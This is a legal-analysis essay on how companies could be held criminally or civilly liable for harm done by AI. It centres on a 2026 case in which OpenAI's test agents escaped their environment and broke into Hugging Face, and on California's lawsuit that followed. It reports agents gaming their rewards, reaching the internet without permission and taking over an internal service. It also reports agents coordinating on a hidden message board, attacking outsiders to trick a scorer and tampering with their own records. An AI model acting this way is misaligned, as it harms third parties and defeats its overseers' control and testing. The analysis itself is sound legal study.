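On 8 September 2026 Uthmeier proposed new criminal penalties for companies. In *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*, Espy (2026) says the penalties would apply when a company's chatbots "engage in crimes". According to WFSU's *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026), they would cover companies whose AI products "aid or abet" crimes.

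Neither description specifies a mental state. If the law applied the existing meaning of abetting to chatbots, prosecutors would again have to look for a purpose, now in the software. The legislature could avoid this by stating what the company must have intended or known, and its choice of mental state would make a large difference.

| Mental state required | When the company would be guilty |
| --- | --- |
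| Purpose | It wanted its chatbot to help people commit crimes |
| Knowledge | It knew that a particular user was planning a crime and let the chatbot continue helping |
| Recklessness | It knew there was a serious risk that its chatbot would help people plan attacks, and it had no good reason for leaving out a safeguard |
| None | Its chatbot helped, however careful the company had been |

An offence that required purpose would add little to the present law. It would cover somebody who sold a chatbot for planning burglaries, but probably not the maker of a general-purpose one. Requiring no mental state would make convictions easier but punish a careful developer as readily as a careless one. Developers might respond by making their chatbots refuse harmless questions about hunting or crime fiction. A failure-to-prevent offence, with a defence for companies that had reasonable procedures,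 would be a less severe alternative.

A knowledge requirement seems fairer, but it would give companies a reason not to review worrying conversations, much as liability can discourage testing. A recklessness standard reduces this problem, because a company can be aware of a danger from tests and complaints without reading the attacker's messages.

Even a recklessness rule would need to specify whose awareness counts, because the reviewer who notices that a chatbot is helping people plan violence may be several levels below anyone who can change the product.

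## A full worked case: OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No user had asked the agents to do this, and OpenAI was both the developer and deployer, so any fault must lie in what people at OpenAI knew and decided.

### What OpenAI knew before the break-in

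On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report with a timeline of the events. The agents broke in while taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use security weaknesses. But OpenAI traced the behaviour to training runs in May.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI's staff knew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8–13 May | Agents with tasks they could not complete looked for ways round their limits and began leaving notes for one another | OpenAI mentions nobody who noticed at the time |
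| About 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw an agent using the shared notes, and instances of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Agents taking ExploitGym explored OpenAI's research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the test and the agents' message board, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | An internal service that agents had taken over stopped working | Responders found that an intruder had administrator-level control. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the routes they knew about |
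| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests | Some staff knew about the compromised service |
| 8–13 July | Agents got out by another route and broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI connected its agents with Hugging Face |
| 16–21 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a break-in | OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly the next day |

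In late May, six weeks before the break-in, OpenAI staff saw agents communicating in ways the company had not intended and getting on to the internet. On 27 June someone considered whether to stop the test and advised against it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these as warning signs that the company missed and failed to act on. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", though only in hindsight.

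This account comes from OpenAI. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also studied the agents' behaviour, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. A claim of recklessness would depend on who saw what in May and June, which they couldn't confirm from that week alone. OpenAI's report names no employees and quotes none of their messages.

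OpenAI's statement about its leaders is also narrow. The company wrote that in early July the message board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". This leaves open whether those leaders knew about the compromised service, and what the managers who ran the tests knew.

### What training had rewarded

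After the break-in, OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that cheating had become more common as training went on. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Agents also learned to search their surroundings for tools that OpenAI had not meant them to use, especially when the proper ones were missing or broken, and sometimes earned rewards for doing so.

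An internal research model carried out most of the break-in. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company had trained it to be highly persistent and to work with other agents, which are ordinary aims for a model meant to finish long jobs. The training records therefore suggest that OpenAI rewarded a bad proxy, task completion, and that the agents foreseeably learned that cheating was one way to complete tasks.

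OpenAI made this discovery after July, so it helps explain why the agents misbehaved but is weak evidence of what anyone was thinking on 27 June. A claimant would look for earlier evidence, such as a June note in which an engineer reported that cheating was rising. OpenAI had known about the general problem for a decade, because its staff wrote in 2016 about the boat that went round in circles collecting points. That knowledge supports a claim of negligence better than one of recklessness.

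The choice of test may have made the break-in more likely. In OpenAI's evaluations, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks went unsolved by every model. These were 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Forlini reports that ExploitGym's creators had suspected some tasks were impossible. If the people running the test knew this, they had reason to expect a very persistent model to look for another way to score.

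### The agents' aim and the company's aim

OpenAI concluded that the agents were looking for solutions to the test, but METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. In this account, the agents had already found a way to produce an answer to any task, but they expected the scorer to reject answers they had not obtained legitimately. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

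On either account, the agents were trying to pass a test. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Dennett's intentional stance would have worked well for predicting what the agents would do next.

Nothing on the public record suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted the break-in. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, said the models were told to hack but "not told to leave the building". OpenAI was trying to measure how good the models were at hacking, and cheating spoiled the measurement. Bratman's comparison of the two bombers also suggests that OpenAI did not intend the break-in, because its plan would have gone better if the agents had never left the test environment.

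The agents also tampered with records of their own actions to deceive the scorer. In a person, this would suggest a guilty conscience, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI's staff had one. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers.

OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents or answer Forlini's question about it. If the prompt told them to get the answer by any available means, that would be evidence of encouragement. An instruction to stay inside the test environment would instead suggest that the writer had thought about escapes and tried to prevent them.

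### California's complaint

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he makes four allegations that bear on the company's state of mind:

- OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. It deliberately left out or removed protections during testing, although it knew that the models could behave destructively.
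- Its internal culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.
- It broke its own policies. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, these included the monitoring called for in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.
- It admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

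Bonta is suing OpenAI for public nuisance and under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and misleading business practices (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He has not charged the company with a crime, and neither claim requires him to prove it wanted to hurt anyone.

He wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Headwaters Wire reports that he also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the total would be small:

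80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000

The total could be much larger if the court also counted misleading statements to users. Even so, an order restricting how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than the penalties.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. Ignoring a sign means having seen it, which could be reckless, while missing one is at most negligent. In August a group of 15 states had been similarly noncommittal when it referred to OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness" to make its products safe, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Bonta was less careful in a newsletter six days after he sued, writing that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details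 of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The complaint's wording fits the evidence better, because OpenAI's staff apparently saw some signs and missed others.

The value of the 80 incidents as evidence depends on when OpenAI learned of them. If it had recorded 30 of them by the end of June, its managers could hardly have thought that the test environment was secure. If it found nearly all of them by searching old logs in August, they show a serious weakness in its monitoring but not what anyone knew in July. The incidents may also range from a brief unauthorised connection to a serious attack. Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to give his office detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

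### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit seemed to target OpenAI alone for a problem that all the leading AI developers had found. He told Boone that OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office.

Some evidence supports the first point. Anthropic and Meta both disclosed after July that their own models had broken into real systems during tests. Four days before Bonta sued, a group of non-profits brought an unfair competition claim against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that an Anthropic model submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police.

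Other companies made the same mistake, which helps OpenAI argue that it did not fall far below normal practice. But OpenAI's staff had seen agents misbehaving in May and June, and the other companies may have had no such warning.

In its technical report, OpenAI called the break-in the result of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", including the impossible tasks, the models' persistence and the messages between agents. The combination may well have been rare, since 80 losses of control would be a tiny proportion of the millions of training and test runs OpenAI reviewed afterwards. But a company that runs millions of tests should expect rare events, and OpenAI's staff had seen agents exchanging messages in May.

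### Three ways to find a guilty state of mind

| Doctrine | What it would need | What is on record | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identification | A senior person who knew that the agents might attack outsiders and let the tests continue | On-call staff advised against stopping on 27 June. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, two days after responders discovered the compromised service | Who approved the restart, how senior they were and what they had read |
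| Aggregation | Facts that different employees learned at work and that together revealed the danger. For recklessness, also a guilty employee or flagrant indifference | One team saw forbidden internet access in May. Responders learned of the message board in June and the compromised service in July | Evidence that OpenAI kept these facts apart deliberately or was indifferent to whether anyone shared them |
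| Corporate culture | Practices that encouraged or tolerated unsafe testing | Reduced safeguards, monitoring that focused on coding rather than research, and a quick restart | Whether a wish for speed explains these practices |

The best candidate for identification is whoever approved the restart. The on-call staff made a clearer decision on 27 June, but they were probably too junior to count as the company. They may also have thought the alert was harmless. Agents in a hacking test are meant to probe computer systems, so an alert about probing could have looked as if the test was working.

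By 5 July, various employees knew between them that agents could reach the internet, exchange messages and take control of an internal service. A court following *Bank of New England* could combine their knowledge and treat OpenAI as knowing all of this, while one following the D.C. Circuit would look for an employee who had put these facts together.

The agents had even more information. METR and Redwood counted about 70,000 messages on the message board where the agents discussed their plans. If a court counted what AI systems know as part of the company's knowledge, as Brady's approach might allow, OpenAI would have known about the break-in while it was happening. But it would be strange to say that OpenAI already knew who was responsible when, on 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. The unread messages are better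 evidence that OpenAI could have found out than that it knew.

Corporate culture fits the allegations in California's complaint most closely, and The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes Bonta calling the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture". On Bant's theory, a court would examine how OpenAI actually ran its tests, including who received alerts and what it took to stop a test. She would presume that OpenAI knew about the reduced safeguards, because the test required them, but not that it knew about the break-in, which contributed nothing to the test.

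OpenAI's decision to restart after two days is ambiguous too. It could mean that OpenAI was in a hurry, or that the repair seemed simple. Messages about deadlines would help settle this, as would evidence of how long OpenAI usually paused after a security failure. If it had stopped for three weeks after a similar failure in 2025, a two-day pause just before an important launch would suggest that it was rushing.

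### Was it reckless to restart the tests?

The decision to resume testing on 7 July is the strongest basis for a claim of recklessness, because responders had just found a serious breach. The danger was substantial because OpenAI was about to run skilled hacking agents, with some of their safeguards off, in an environment that agents had recently compromised. The likely victims included companies that had never agreed to take part.

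It is harder to show that the person who approved the restart was aware of this danger. Before testing resumed, OpenAI had removed the shared credential from new research work, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and restricted what agents could ask the service to do. It had also reported the fault to the service's supplier. The agents later got out through a weakness OpenAI had not known about. If that person honestly believed the repairs had solved the problem, they were not consciously disregarding it.

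The repairs closed some routes but did not make the agents less inclined to look for new ones. A manager who saw the episode as a software fault might easily overlook this. One who also knew that agents had reached the internet in May would have had much more reason to expect another escape, so how people passed the May observation through the company is very important.

OpenAI had a good reason to run the tests, because it needed to know what its models could do before it could design safeguards for them. A filter that blocked hacking would have hidden the models' real abilities, but monitoring that only alerted staff need not have changed their scores. OpenAI later ran its automatic reviewer, a model that checks agents' actions, on records of the break-in and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. The reviewer was already part of the company's coding product, so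 leaving it out of the tests is hard to justify unless there was some practical obstacle.

OpenAI's rules would partly determine whether the restart was a gross departure from proper conduct. If the version of the Preparedness Framework in force in July required continuous monitoring of these tests, a manager who knew that and went ahead without it would find that decision hard to defend. Failing to notice the rule would be less serious.

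On the public record, negligence is much easier to support than recklessness, but the message approving the restart could change that. A message such as "They got out in May as well, but we can't lose another week" would be strong evidence of conscious disregard. One such as "The supplier's fault is fixed and the agents are contained" would suggest an honest mistake, even though the agents turned out not to be contained.

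### Treating the agents as employees

Even with such a message, prosecutors would struggle to find a suitable charge. In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Slabe (2026) argues that no existing offence squarely fits the conduct. A human who did what the agents did would have committed several crimes, but an AI system is not a legal person, and the American and English rules on corporate crime both depend on finding a human being with a guilty mind.

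Diamantis proposes to remove this obstacle by extending the rule that makes employers answerable for their staff. As Slabe describes the proposal, if a company controls an AI system and benefits from what it does, the system's conduct should count as the company's own. A court would in effect treat the AI as an employee, and could then infer the company's state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct.

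This might not cover the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI owned the computers and could shut the agents down, but it did not know what they were doing. It also gained nothing from having them cheat on its own test. An employee who steals the answers to a staff exam is not acting for the employer's benefit, as one who steals a rival's customer list might be. Prosecutors could reply that the agents were doing a task OpenAI had set and were trying to get the result it rewarded.

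Slabe gives three reasons for preferring a new offence:

- Diamantis's rule would ignore the company's precautions. If the agent's act is automatically the company's act, a developer with excellent safeguards is in the same position as one with none.
- An AI system has no state of mind, so a court would have to infer the company's from a pattern. Proving the pattern could be difficult and expensive.
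- Prosecutors would have to fit the AI's behaviour into the definition of an existing crime. Under an offence that starts from harm, they would only need to prove the harm and its connection with the company's system.

The first reason is the strongest, but it applies less to the way Diamantis would infer a state of mind, because jurors who looked at the company's conduct as a whole could take good safeguards into account. The second is a fair practical objection, but if a company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, those incidents might form the pattern. Prosecutors would still have to show how many of them the company knew about.

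### An offence of failing to prevent harm

Slabe modelled his offence on a British one. Under section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a large organisation is guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud intending to benefit it. The organisation escapes conviction if it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. In Slabe's version, prosecutors would have to prove two things:

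1. An AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by law. The system need not have known or intended anything.
2. The defendant developed and deployed the system. Deployment would include using it internally, so a test like OpenAI's would count.

The company could then avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm. Slabe describes this as a negligence offence in substance, with the burden of proof reversed.

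The missing evidence would then count against OpenAI. Prosecutors would no longer need to find out who approved the restart or what that person had read. OpenAI would have to explain why the test continued after 27 June and why restarting on 7 July was reasonable. It could point to its isolated environment, its alerts and its repairs. A jury might find the repairs reasonable but not the lack of closer monitoring.

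Some details would need more work. Nobody has set the threshold, so it is hard to know whether the break-in would reach it. The agents took private code and credentials but apparently injured no one. The phrase "developed and deployed" could also exclude a company that runs a dangerous product on another developer's model, such as the companion app maker that switched off a safety filter.

### Who should have to prove what?

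In an ordinary criminal trial, a jury that is unsure whether the company was careless must acquit it. Under Slabe's offence, the jury would have to convict unless the company showed that it had probably taken every reasonable precaution. Jurors who thought there was a 45% chance that it had would acquit it under the ordinary rule but convict it under Slabe's.

That is a serious objection, because a criminal conviction is supposed to express blame. Slabe uses a similar argument against strict criminal liability, writing that convicting a company that was ready to prove it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation. The offence he proposes would let that company defend itself, but it could still convict a careful one with poor records. A small developer might have tested its model thoroughly but kept few notes, while a large one could produce a thousand pages on precautions its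 engineers ignored.

The US Constitution also poses a difficulty, because it requires prosecutors to prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt. Legislatures can require defendants to prove some defences, but if carelessness is what makes the conduct criminal, the company's lawyers would argue that prosecutors must prove it.

Slabe argues that the burden of proof should fall on the side that has the evidence. California's difficulty getting evidence from OpenAI supports him, if Bonta's account is accurate. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and a few dozen redacted communications, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Reversing the burden would also give companies less reason to stay ignorant by avoiding testing, because they would then have little to show the jury.

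The American precedents Slabe cites are less persuasive. In *Dotterweich* (1943) and *Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld convictions of senior officers who had not committed the acts themselves, but those cases were about the liability of individuals. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 to failing to maintain adequate controls against money laundering, but that offence requires wilfulness, a much higher standard than negligence.

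One compromise would make the company produce evidence of its precautions but require prosecutors to prove those precautions inadequate. OpenAI would still have to disclose its files, but a jury with a reasonable doubt would acquit it. Prosecutors would lose some of the advantage Slabe wants to give them, although they would start with far more information than California apparently has.

### Strict liability in civil law

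The legal scholar Gabriel Weil would require compensation regardless of fault. As Slabe explains, Weil compares developing frontier AI with keeping wild animals. A tiger's owner pays for the injuries it causes, even if the cage was well built. Under the same rule, OpenAI would pay for the damage to Hugging Face whether or not anyone had noticed the agents' behaviour in May.

Weil's rule goes further than Ayres and Balkin's proposal to judge companies by objective standards such as reasonable care, because a developer would pay compensation even if it had met those standards. Developers would also have less incentive to avoid finding out about dangers, because ignorance would not reduce the compensation they owed.

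Slabe is sympathetic to strict liability for compensation but would not use it for serious crimes. He also warns that AI has a wider range of benefits than most activities under strict liability, so a rule that penalises careful developers might deter useful work. This concern is greater for criminal convictions than for compensation, because a developer can insure itself against some civil claims or treat them as a cost of testing. If the developer did not pay, an innocent victim would bear the cost.

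Strict liability would help only if the victim made a claim. Instead of suing OpenAI, Hugging Face formed a partnership with it to repair the damage. Slabe thinks this was a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on others in the industry. Hugging Face may have received compensation privately, but nobody outside the two companies can tell. Because the case never reached court, no judge ordered OpenAI to hand over the messages about restarting the tests.
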